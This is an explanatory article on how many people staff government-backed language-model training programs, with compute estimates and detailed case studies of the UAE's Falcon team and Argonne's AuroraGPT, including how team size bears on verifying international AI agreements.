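# Team sizes of government and sovereign AI model training programs

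## State-backed training programs and how their staff are counted

A large language model produces text by calculating with billions of numerical values called parameters. Developers set these values in a training run, a continuous computation that can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models. Governments also pay for training, usually because they want a sovereign model, which a country trains itself to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Those suppliers can raise their prices, change how the model behaves or cut off the service.

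A state-backed program is an AI training effort that a government owns, runs or mainly pays for. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments co-written by leaders of the Swiss and Singaporean efforts, uses a similar definition. It says a government "builds" a model when it controls the model's development, whatever the legal form of the body that does the work. Only buying access to a company's model, as Australia's government did in a 12-month contract with OpenAI, does not count as a program in this sense.

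A state program that further trains somebody else's open model still has a training team, though the team's job can be far smaller than training a model from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION team trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on about 200 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words), while Meta had used more than 15 trillion. A national model is therefore weak evidence of how much training a country's own people can do.

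The size of these teams also matters for arms control. If states agree to restrict the training of powerful models, one of them might break the agreement with a covert program. How well it could hide the program depends partly on how many people would have to know. Public programs offer some evidence of that number, but no public state program has both trained a model at the frontier of its day and disclosed its full staff, so any estimate for a covert program is an inference.

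### Who employs the staff

Lu and colleagues sort programs by the kind of body that carries them out: a ministry or agency, a public research institute or national laboratory, or a company that the state owns, funds or can steer. Sorting them by who employs the staff and what share of their time they spend on the model is more useful for counting people. Most public programs then fall into one of four arrangements.

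A state institute can hire its own team, as the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates did for its Falcon models. The team is then on one payroll, and the institute could in principle produce an exact count. A national laboratory can instead lend people it already employs. Scientists at Argonne, a US Department of Energy laboratory, lead the eight working groups of AuroraGPT, a project begun in March 2024 to train models for science. Scientists on loan may keep their other projects, which makes it hard to decide whom to count. Universities and supercomputing centers can also pool staff, as they did for Switzerland's Apertus, and then no single employer has the full list.

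In the fourth arrangement, governments fund companies. India's government has committed 10,000 crore rupees, about $1.14 billion, to a mission that combines national computing infrastructure with support for private firms such as Sarvam AI, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025), a preprint on national AI policy. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to develop Arabic models. Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose their staffing, even when they are publicly funded, so the staff of these programs are probably the hardest to count from outside.

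### The work, from data to cluster

Engineers first collect text, largely from web crawls, then filter out duplicates and junk and decide how much of each source to use. Lawyers advise on what the team may use. Some material isn't online, so the SEA-LION team had to conduct field interviews to get text about rural farming and the lives of migrant workers. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on Hugging Face's own training of open models, ranks data curation as by far the largest influence on model quality.

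Systems engineers prepare the software that spreads one model over many chips and saves its state at intervals, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. They usually build on one of several free training frameworks. Lu and colleagues caution that these free tools suffice for smaller models but lag well behind commercial ones at hundreds of billions of parameters, and that engineers with experience at that scale are extremely scarce. Good software can halve the time and cost of a run, so a team without such engineers needs more chips to do the same work. Researchers use the same software to train many small trial models, changing one feature at a time, before they commit the cluster to a large one.

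The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large dataset, typically by repeatedly predicting the next token. A few researchers watch the error curve for signs of trouble, and engineers on call restart the computation when hardware fails, which happens often. During 54 days of pretraining its largest Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day. More than half came from faults in the chips or their memory. Mistakes in the setup can set training back further than broken hardware. One such mistake led Hugging Face to restart the run for one of its small models after a trillion tokens.

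Pretraining itself may need very few people. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. This practitioners' rule of thumb assumes that others have already built a good dataset, tested software and a working cluster. For BLOOM, an earlier open model that Hugging Face helped develop, dozens of contributors worked for a year on the training software, the data and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens).

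Post-training is the further training that makes a model follow instructions, reason or act. It tends to take more people than pretraining because it includes many separate jobs, such as mathematics, code, safety and individual languages, and each needs its own specialists and carefully chosen examples. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Apertus, lists nearly three times as many names under post-training as under pretraining.

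Evaluators test the model throughout, and "red teams" try to provoke it into harmful or forbidden behavior. For a sovereign model, some of this work requires people who know the local languages. The SEA-LION team found no good tests for Lao or Khmer, so it created its own.

System administrators look after the training cluster's machines and network, and other staff handle power, cooling and physical security. They often work for a supercomputing center or a cloud company, and may serve dozens of other users at the same time.

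People in these roles cannot easily replace one another. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can set a frontier project back by months or even years. A head count does not show whether a team has such a person.

### How large a run is

Ten people who train a tiny model have done something different from ten who train a huge one, so a staff figure means little without the size of the run. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the standard estimate for a language model is

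training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token in training. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, uses 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to correct the error, uses 4 because each layer needs two more calculations of the same size, one for its own parameters and one to carry the correction back to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the full derivation. The rule leaves out smaller terms, such as the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text.

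The European Commission's guidelines for AI providers include a worked example of calculating training compute, according to the news site PPC Land's article *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²², FLOP.

For many recent models, the compute estimate should count only the active parameters. These mixture-of-experts models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 18.

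If a developer has not published these figures, one can estimate the number of operations from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved, which is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, applies this to an OpenAI image model. It multiplies 2,500 chip-days by 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30 percent achieved, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The group prefers to count operations directly when it can, because the achieved fraction is usually a guess.

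Either method covers only the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times the computing used in its final run. Epoch AI later compared three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs used less than half of each company's research computing, which points to the upper part of that range. Dividing a run's FLOP by team size will therefore understate how much computing each person directs.

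### Four counts of people

Published staff figures for AI projects can refer to different groups. Suppose an institute with 600 employees trains a model. Ten people work on it full time, three of whom operate the pretraining run. Forty others, inside and outside the institute, each spend a quarter of their time on it, and the acknowledgments in the technical report list everyone by name. This hypothetical example follows a common pattern.

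| Count | Who is in it | Invented project |
|---|---|---|
| People operating the run | Those who start, watch and repair the pretraining computation | 3 |
| Core team | Those whose main job for months is to build and train the model | 10 |
| Named contributors | Everyone the technical report credits, however small the part | 50 |
| All employees | Everyone on the institution's payroll, whether or not they touched the model | 600 |

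A newspaper could accurately report any of these numbers as the project's team size. Hugging Face's two or three people belong in the top row, and press releases about national AI institutes often give the kind of count in the bottom row.

Full-time equivalents measure the amount of work rather than the number of people, so four people who each spend a quarter of their time on a project count as one. A project with ten full-time staff and forty people at quarter time has 20 full-time equivalents, but 50 people know about it. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to research statistics, defines full-time equivalents and headcount separately. It also separates a body's own research staff from outside contributors, which matters for programs that borrow much of their labor.

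The institute's 50 staff do the work of 20 full-time employees, but all 50 matter for secrecy, because someone who spends ten hours a week on a project can reveal it as easily as someone who spends forty. The institute could get the same amount of work from 20 people by replacing its forty part-timers with ten full-timers who had the necessary skills. Universities have little reason to do this, but a state trying to hide a program has a strong one. The headcount of an open academic project may therefore overstate how many people a covert program doing the same amount of work would need.

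The number of people who know about a covert program matters for verifying that parties to an agreement comply with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US policy institute RAND, describes six layers of checks, three of which work through people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and espionage. All three rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group silent, since anyone who knows of a covert program could report it or let something slip under questioning. The paper describes the effectiveness of these checks as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

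Lists of named contributors are a rough measure of team size, because developers define core contributors differently and leave some people out. In the lists that Baker and colleagues compared, core contributors make up about 30 percent of the names for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 57 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini, and there is no reason to think the two projects divided the work that differently. In its report, OpenAI also thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure, apparently without naming the staff who did it. For a hidden data center, Baker and colleagues would add officials, construction and maintenance workers, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and legal staff to the people who might have something to report. Some of them would know very little. An electrician who wires the building, for example, would know that it exists and uses a lot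 of power but might never learn what its machines compute.

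## A state institute that hires its own team: the UAE's Falcon models

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon language models. According to its Falcon website, TII is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees technology research for Abu Dhabi's government. The site describes TII's scientists, researchers and engineers only in general terms and gives no headcount for the institute or the Falcon team. A total for the institute would not help much, since Falcon comes from one part of it, the AI and Digital Science Research Centre. The author lists of the Falcon technical reports are better evidence of the team's size. Some also record who did which job, which makes it possible to follow the team from 2023 to 2026.

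### LightOn's part in the first models

TII did not build the first Falcon models with its own staff alone, so the team is harder to count than it would be with a single employer. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes the web text used to train the models. Five of the paper's nine authors worked for LightOn, a French AI company, and four worked for TII.

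Five months later, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) described the models themselves, which have 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. Its 14 authors include all nine from the earlier paper, but all are now listed under TII and none under LightOn. The five LightOn authors may have changed employers, or the institute may have put only its own name on a joint project. Either way, a reader who saw only the second paper would conclude that TII had done all the work in-house.

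An appendix divides the work into 13 jobs and names the people who did each. Three people from the LightOn group ran the pretraining: Baptiste Pannier, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow. Pannier and Hesslow also wrote the software that spread the training over thousands of chips. The appendix names only people from the LightOn group for four jobs: pretraining, training software, hardware checks and the software for running the finished models. The other authors had a larger share of the data preparation, and one of them, Quentin Malartic, worked on six jobs.

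TII seems to have hired from abroad for its scarcest skill, experience with very large training runs. A public institute can do that openly, but a government that wanted to hide its program would risk exposure with every foreign engineer it hired.

Launay is listed under eight jobs, while five of the 14 people are listed under only one, such as preparing books or testing optimizers (the rules that adjust the parameters after each step). The core team was therefore probably smaller than 14, although someone with one listed job may still have worked on it full time. Three people ran pretraining, which matches Hugging Face's estimate of two or three, even though their group had to write the software first.

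An early decision about data also saved labor. Developers often combine web pages with books, papers and other sources that people select and clean one at a time. Penedo and colleagues wanted trillions of tokens, so they ruled out labor-intensive curation and used automatic filters, which discarded nearly 90 percent of the documents in the original web crawl. In their tests, models trained only on the filtered web text did better than models trained on The Pile, a well-known curated collection. The Falcon team still added some curated text, but most of the final training mix came from the web.

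### The Falcon-180B run

Almazrouei and colleagues trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate gives

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Their own figure is 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the two figures agree. The 40-billion-parameter model took 2,800 petaflop-days, so the same small group went on to a run that used more than 15 times as much compute.

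For its largest run, Falcon-180B, TII rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon Web Services. Its next model, trained on the same type of chip, ran at about 150 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, training Falcon-180B on 4,096 chips would take about 71 days, or longer if the team did not have all of them throughout. This fits the published timeline, in which the team began work on its software in August 2022, started training in December and finished in the first half of 2023.

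In less than a year, it had produced what it considered one of the three best language models in the world. Even if that was right, the 14 names on the paper are not a full staff list for a frontier model. The model was trained in Amazon's data centers, where Amazon employees looked after the buildings, hardware and network. The paper thanks the Amazon team for support that let the project scale up to 4,096 chips, but names only one of its members. The number of others who helped is unknown. A covert program with its own data center would have to find such people itself, and one that rented chips would have to hide its purpose from the cloud company.

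Good engineers also let TII use cheaper equipment. The rented chips had relatively slow connections, at 50 gigabits per second each, and only 40 gigabytes of memory, but the custom training software worked within both limits.

### A new team after 2023

*Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Chowdhury et al., 2024) lists 17 authors, all at TII. Only three had worked on the first models, and none came from the LightOn group. Training the 11-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of Falcon-180B's total, yet its report has three more authors than Falcon-180B's. This is probably because the team had more kinds of work to do, including training a version that can interpret images and adapting its web filters by hand for ten languages besides English.

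*Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) lists only seven authors for a 7-billion-parameter model with a new architecture, trained mostly on 256 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. The run took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about two-thirds as much as Falcon2-11B. But the team took most of its training data from Falcon2-11B and reused the tokenizer of the first Falcon models, and the author list leaves out the people who did that earlier work.

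The team size of Falcon 3, a family of four models from the end of 2024, is harder to determine because it seems to have no published author list. Author profiles on NVIDIA's website link two engineers, *Jingwei Zuo* and *Dhia Eddine Rhaiem*, to the models. Both also worked on Falcon Mamba, so the two teams overlapped. Rhaiem worked on infrastructure, data and both stages of training, and took part in five Falcon releases, so adding up the staff of separate releases would count Rhaiem five times.

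The fullest list is in the report on Falcon-H1, a family of six models. Zuo, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2025), in *Falcon-H1*, name 27 people:

- seven core contributors
- 14 people for data and evaluation
- three for the computing platform and infrastructure
- three for compressing the models and making them work with other software

The seven core contributors are the same seven who wrote the Falcon Mamba report. The Technology Innovation Institute's launch post two months earlier named only six of them, omitting Hakim Hacid, the research center's chief researcher. The core team therefore has six or seven members, depending on whether one counts the person in charge.

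A method for reusing settings partly explains how so few people could train six models. Researchers normally search for a good learning rate and similar settings at each model size. The Falcon-H1 team tuned them on one model and used formulas to convert them for the others. According to the launch post, this greatly reduced the time spent on experiments and let the team train all six models in parallel.

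The more recent papers come from smaller groups within TII. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 further training in reasoning. Eight of the ten authors had contributed to Falcon-H1, but only Hacid was on its core team. Other AI models, rather than people, wrote the worked solutions, and software checked many of the answers, which is one way to reduce the staff that post-training needs.

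Another group works on Arabic. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2025) credits six people. TII then announced three Arabic models based on Falcon-H1 in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026). In October 2026 it released Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model that specializes in the Emirati dialect (Al-Ittihad, *"Technology Innovation" Launches "Falcon Emirati" and Arabic AI Models*, 2026). The release post, *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2026), credits at least four people, including two of the six from the 2025 paper. The 20 accounts shown near the post's title belong to readers who upvoted it.

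| Publication | People named | Of these, on the 14-person list of 2023 | Estimated FLOP, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, June 2023 | 9 | 9 | (dataset) |
| Falcon series, November 2023 | 14 | 14 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon2-11B, July 2024 | 17 | 3 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Falcon Mamba, October 2024 | 7 | 0 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-H1, July 2025 | 27 | 1 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon3-7B for Arabic, 2025 | 6 | 0 | (further training) |
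| Falcon-H1R, January 2026 | 10 | 0 | (further training) |
| Falcon-Emirati, October 2026 | at least 4 | none of the 4 | unknown |

The team has probably grown. The publications from 2025 and 2026 name at least 35 different people, compared with 14 in 2023. The figure of 35 is not the team's size on any one day, because the later lists cover more than a year and at least one core contributor had left before the Falcon-H1 report appeared. The lists also don't include hours worked, so they can't be used to calculate full-time equivalents.

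The eight publications name at least 52 different people, almost twice as many as the longest single list. Ruxandra Cojocaru is the only one of the original 14 on the Falcon-H1 list. The second team was more stable, with eight of the 17 people listed on the Falcon2 report still contributing a year later. Former staff are no longer part of the team, but they still know what they worked on. Within a few years, a covert program with the same turnover would have far more people who could expose it than it employed at any one time.

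### Why the models became smaller

After Falcon-180B, TII turned to models with between half a billion and 34 billion parameters. Its main stated reason was to let more people run them. Falcon-180B typically needs eight high-end chips to produce answers, while the institute designed Falcon2-11B to fit on a single, cheaper chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hacid told the trade publication Capacity, in the interview *Inside Falcon*, that the team wanted Falcon 3 to work on consumer devices because many people have no access to high-end chips. He also had robots in mind, because a robot that has to send its observations to a distant data center may do something wrong before the answer comes back.

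Researchers had also learned to improve small models by training them on more text. Malartic and colleagues found that Falcon2-11B outperformed the first generation's 40-billion-parameter model, which is almost four times its size.

The departure of the LightOn engineers is another possible explanation. They had written the training software and run the pretraining, and the next two models with published TII author lists took much less compute to train. The evidence does not rule this out, but any loss of ability was temporary. The largest Falcon-H1 model has 33.6 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Falcon-180B, but it was trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly the same as Falcon-180B. All six Falcon-H1 models together took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the three original Falcon models.

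An almost entirely new team had repeated the institute's largest run within about two years. Its job was easier in some ways because better chips and free software had become available and a smaller model is simpler to spread over many machines. Still, the result suggests that a state institute can lose the people who built its first large model and recover fairly quickly, at least at this scale.

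### People the lists leave out

Neither the 2023 appendix nor the Falcon-H1 report has a category for lawyers, purchasing staff or administrators, though somebody had to negotiate the contract for thousands of rented chips and somebody at the institute or the council had to approve the money. The 14 and 27 names are therefore closer to a count of technical contributors than of everyone who knew about the work.

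TII may not have an official figure for the size of the Falcon team. Its staff move between releases, and some appear to work on Falcon only briefly, so any count would depend on the date and on who counts as a member. Online directories are not a reliable substitute for an official figure. LLMpeople's *Falcon-H1* page links five researchers to the report instead of 27, and gives the wrong title and date. One of the five, Mohammad Hassanin, is not on the report's author list. Such pages can be used to find names to look up, but the count has to come from the report.

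### The K2 models at Abu Dhabi's AI university

Abu Dhabi also backs the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university. The institute develops K2, a model family separate from Falcon. In September 2026 it released six K2 Horizon models, one of them small enough to run on a watch, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*.

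It is unclear how many people built the K2 models. The institute published the training data and code along with them, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). TII was less open with its first models, releasing only 600 billion of the 5 trillion tokens in its web dataset. A complete release like K2's could reduce the number of staff another program needs. Falcon Mamba's seven authors saved work by reusing their own institute's data, and any team can now do the same with K2's.

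## A national laboratory that lends its staff: AuroraGPT

Argonne National Laboratory began AuroraGPT in March 2024 and named it after Aurora, the laboratory's supercomputer outside Chicago and the project's main training site. Argonne staffed the project with its own scientists, who keep their other duties. The laboratory seems to have published no full staff list, so outsiders have to work out who is on the team from slides, papers and annual reports.

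Argonne pays for the project from its internal research fund, Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), according to *AuroraGPT*, a set of conference slides by Thakur (2025), one of the project's leaders. The fund supports early ideas until they are mature enough to compete for regular government money. A contractor, UChicago Argonne, LLC, manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *2025 LDRD Annual Report*. A count of federal civil servants would therefore leave out the laboratory's scientists, even though the government pays for the work.

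### The people Argonne names

The project's eight working groups cover planning, data, pretraining, evaluation, post-training, inference (running the finished models for users), distribution and communication. The last two deal with licenses, releases and publicity, which a secret project could mostly do without.

Thakur's September 2025 slides listed 16 people in 18 leadership posts, because Ian Foster and Rinku Gupta each held two. Six of the 16 were in the planning group. Three months later, *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) listed the same 16 people and two more, one in evaluation and one in communication.

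Sixteen is a minimum, since the slides list the groups' leaders but leave out most of their members. The data group built a program called AdaParse that turns PDF files of scientific papers into text. Eight of the AdaParse paper's 13 authors are not on either list of leaders. Foreman also credits Marieme Ngom with the project's optimizers. Adding these nine people to the 18 leaders makes at least 27. Some of the eight may have worked only on AdaParse, which is also useful outside AuroraGPT, and so may not have needed to know much about the model.

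Several leaders have other large jobs. Rick Stevens, who heads AuroraGPT, also runs Argonne's directorate for computing, environment and life sciences, according to *ANL History and the Big Picture AI Landscape* (Stevens, 2024). Foster directs the data science and learning division and is a professor at the University of Chicago, according to the podcast Science in Parallel (2025). Azton Wells, who helps lead post-training, ran a separate internal project on models for cosmology in fiscal year 2025. Argonne does not seem to have published how many hours anyone spends on AuroraGPT, so an outsider cannot convert the 16 leaders into full-time equivalents.

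No public source seems to give a total for the team either. Argonne National Laboratory's *About the Organization* mentions "diverse specialists" in eight groups but gives no headcount. The project's publication list, Argonne National Laboratory's *Publications*, has about 25 entries on subjects including astronomy, protein design and weather forecasting. None is a technical report on the language model, so, unlike with Falcon, there are no acknowledgments to count.

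The annual reports on internal research cover only projects that ended during the year. AuroraGPT is in neither the 2025 report nor Argonne National Laboratory's *2024 LDRD Annual Report*. It may appear once it ends, but the entries list a project's investigators without giving the time they spent on it. The notes to Foster's podcast interview describe his role but don't give the team's size, and Stevens's press remarks were about the project's aims.

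The only firm upper limit on Argonne's own contribution is the size of the laboratory, which had about 3,900 employees and 1,000 students in 2024. AuroraGPT could borrow any of them who had the right skills without advertising a job, which makes its growth much harder for outsiders to see than if it hired new staff.

### From a trillion parameters to seven billion

Early reports described a far larger model than any the project had shown by the end of 2025. Fudzilla's *Intel details Aurora supercomputer* reported plans for models with up to 1 trillion parameters. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that scientists were already training one, using 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes. Each node is a computer with six Intel chips, and each chip has two halves, called tiles, that software can treat as separate processors.

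The plan had some arithmetic behind it. Argonne and its partners discussed it at an early meeting of the Trillion Parameter Consortium, a network of laboratories, universities and companies that want to build large models for science. The slides, Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Generative AI for Science*, assume that Aurora performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for 2 million seconds, or about 23 days:

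2 × 10¹⁹ × 2 × 10⁶ = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

By the usual formula, that is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on more than 6 trillion tokens. But the assumed speed was optimistic. Foster (2024) writes in *AuroraGPT* that each of the machine's 127,488 tiles can multiply matrices at 180 trillion operations per second, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the whole machine, and expects language models to reach about 40 percent of that. At that rate, the run would take about 50 days.

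The consortium also expected people to watch the run around the clock, because the largest models had crashed 10 to 30 times during training. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. A team can manage with fewer if its engineers will take calls at night.

In November 2024, Martin (2024) still listed a trillion parameters as AuroraGPT's goal. The model that Argonne actually trained, AuroraGPT-7B, has 7 billion. It learned from 2 trillion tokens on 64 of Aurora's nodes, which took

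6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

That is about 1/480 of the computing in the trillion-parameter plan and 1/45 of what Falcon-180B used.

Argonne seems to have borrowed part of the model's design from Meta but done all of the pretraining itself, whereas Singapore's SEA-LION team gave Meta's finished model further training. ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, a case study by the Argonne facility that runs Aurora, says the developers adapted Meta's Llama 3. They changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit the hardware, so Meta's parameters would no longer have fit, and Foreman describes the models as trained "entirely from scratch".

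By December 2025 the team had also trained AuroraGPT-2B, a model with only 2 billion parameters, on 7 trillion tokens, which again comes to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The team trained it on 256 nodes and on 520, and both runs stayed stable. It was therefore an advance in running the machine more than in model size.

Foreman's slides include a much larger model, AERIS, which forecasts the weather and comes in sizes up to 80 billion parameters. It ran on 120,960 tiles, about 95 percent of Aurora, at a sustained 10¹⁹ operations per second. AERIS was trained on weather records and is designed differently from a language model, but the run shows that Argonne's scientists and their collaborators can use nearly the whole computer at once.

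The case study describes a more modest plan for the language models than the early talk did. The models would range from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters "or more", each trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Training a 400-billion-parameter model this way would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than Falcon-180B took and 57 times as much as AuroraGPT-7B.

Aurora is large enough to train a much bigger model than AuroraGPT-7B. At the 40 percent that Foster assumed, the whole machine could do all the computing for AuroraGPT-7B in about two and a half hours, and for a 400-billion-parameter model in about six days. But other projects also need the computer, and the language-model software may not run that well across all of it. The small models also fit the project's stated goal, which was to build the infrastructure and expertise for training models at scale, according to the summary of a talk,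 Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT* (2024). A laboratory can learn a good deal about that from a 7-billion-parameter run, so the gap between plan and result is weak evidence that Argonne lacked the people to train a larger model.

### The work of adapting to Intel's chips

Most free training software was written for Nvidia chips, but Aurora uses Intel chips, so Argonne's developers had to adapt it before they could train large models. No public source reports how many hours this took, but descriptions of the work suggest it took a lot of skilled labor.

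They started with Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training framework that they also ran on Polaris, an older Argonne supercomputer with Nvidia chips. For Aurora, they needed new ways to divide the model and data among the tiles and save the model's state without holding up training. ALCF reports spending "considerable effort" converting saved models between this framework's format and the widely used Hugging Face format. Foreman calls the undertaking "incredibly difficult in practice" and partly blames the new hardware and existing software's poor support for it. Other users' jobs could also make the shared file system unstable.

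One such problem was slow indexing. Before each run, the software built an index of where to find each piece of text, which took about an hour for 2 trillion tokens because a single processor did all the work. A developer who restarted the program eight times while looking for a bug could lose a working day. The team rewrote the code to spread the task over many processors, which cut the wait to two minutes.

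Intel engineers helped make AuroraGPT's training possible before the project began, but no list of the project's staff would include them. They spent weeks at a time in basement laboratories in Chicago while Intel and Argonne were getting Aurora to work, according to Intel's *From Circuits to Scale*.

A country that cannot buy Nvidia chips would face a similar problem. It would need more software specialists than the Falcon team did, or more time, at least until someone had adapted the tools. Other teams could then reuse them. Argonne, for example, has published its version of Megatron-DeepSpeed.

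### A 220-billion-parameter model with four authors

A separate group has trained language models with many more parameters on Aurora. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mula family, whose largest model has 220 billion parameters. The paper has four authors, all at Intel's Parallel Computing Lab in India.

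Mula-220B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 10 billion parameters for each token. The group wanted to show that its software could handle a model of this size, so it stopped training after 100 billion tokens. That took

6 × 10 billion × 100 billion = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

about a fourteenth as much as AuroraGPT-7B, although Mula-220B has more than 30 times as many parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
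|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | about 6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Mula-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Mula-220B | 220 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |

The group trained two smaller models on a full 4 trillion tokens. One of them, Mula-7B, scored an average of 67.0 percent on nine standard tests, compared with 68.5 percent for a model of the same design from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. So the software worked on a complete run as well as in short demonstrations. The main training runs of all five Mula models used about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP in total, slightly less than AuroraGPT-7B alone.

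Four people could do this partly because they skipped much of the work that occupies AuroraGPT's eight groups. They used the Allen Institute's dataset and model designs, compared their results on existing tests and did no post-training. They also worked for the company that makes Aurora's chips, so the hardware was probably easier for them to use than for most outsiders.

They did write their own training library, Optimus. It alternates between two saved copies of the model's state, in case a crash ruins one during a save. If a node fails, the library restarts the run with a spare. It also replaces nodes that keep running but produce invalid numbers. Such software does some of the round-the-clock monitoring that the Trillion Parameter Consortium had planned for. In tests on up to 12,288 tiles, nearly a tenth of the machine, Mula-220B kept about 90 percent of the efficiency it had on 384 tiles.

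More people were involved than the four authors, who thank Argonne for access to Aurora and for support throughout the work but do not name the staff who provided it. The count of four leaves out whoever supplied the data and a working cluster, as does Hugging Face's estimate of two or three people for pretraining.

### Outside partners, volunteers and other people's models

The Trillion Parameter Consortium had more than 80 member organizations by October 2024, including most of the big US national laboratories, Japan's RIKEN institute, Nvidia, Microsoft Research and AI Singapore. In the early plan, chip makers would adapt software to their own products, laboratories would prepare data and design evaluations, and universities would help with safety and language research. The consortium only coordinates, and members build their own models at their own sites. Its membership can't be used as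 a head count for AuroraGPT because many members may never have worked on the project.

Foster has since made a broader case for joint work. The abstract of Foster's 2025 conference talk, *Trillion-Parameter Foundation Models as Discovery Accelerators*, calls for the research community to develop shared models and a platform that links them to data, supercomputers and robots. The goal of a trillion-parameter model remained, but by then it was a goal for many institutions to pursue together.

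The laboratories also borrow their own scientists for a day at a time. On February 28, 2025, about 1,500 of them volunteered at nine national laboratories to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. According to Thakur, they worked on more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 answers, about ten each. OpenAI staff attended, and one aim was to help the companies improve their models.

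AuroraGPT also stood to gain, because its post-training group needed more examples of scientists talking with a model, and Thakur's slides list the event as a source of help. If everyone stayed for a full working day, the session supplied roughly seven person-years of expert labor, almost none of which would appear in a staff count. A program can use many people this way without making them members of the team. The participants knew whose models they were testing, but scientists don't need that information to judge an answer in chemistry.

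Existing models save Argonne some labor too. For a test of astronomy knowledge that Thakur presents, researchers had Google's Gemini write 4,425 multiple-choice questions from 885 review articles, then checked 200 of the questions by hand. Argonne's service for running language models offers about 30 models. Four are versions of AuroraGPT, and most of the others come from companies, including a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Scientists who need a capable assistant don't have to wait for Argonne to train one, which may make it harder to justify lending more people to the project.

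### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy now has a much larger AI program, the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025. It applies AI to research across the national laboratories, several of which have long experience of classified work. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reported on its $5 billion start in July 2026. By November it had grown to nearly 300 research projects, according to a Bloomberg report summarized on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* page. The department says AI made one simulation of the power grid run 1,000 times faster. Much of the mission's work probably applies AI to a particular problem in this way, without needing its own large language model, so the number of projects is a poor guide to the number of people training models.

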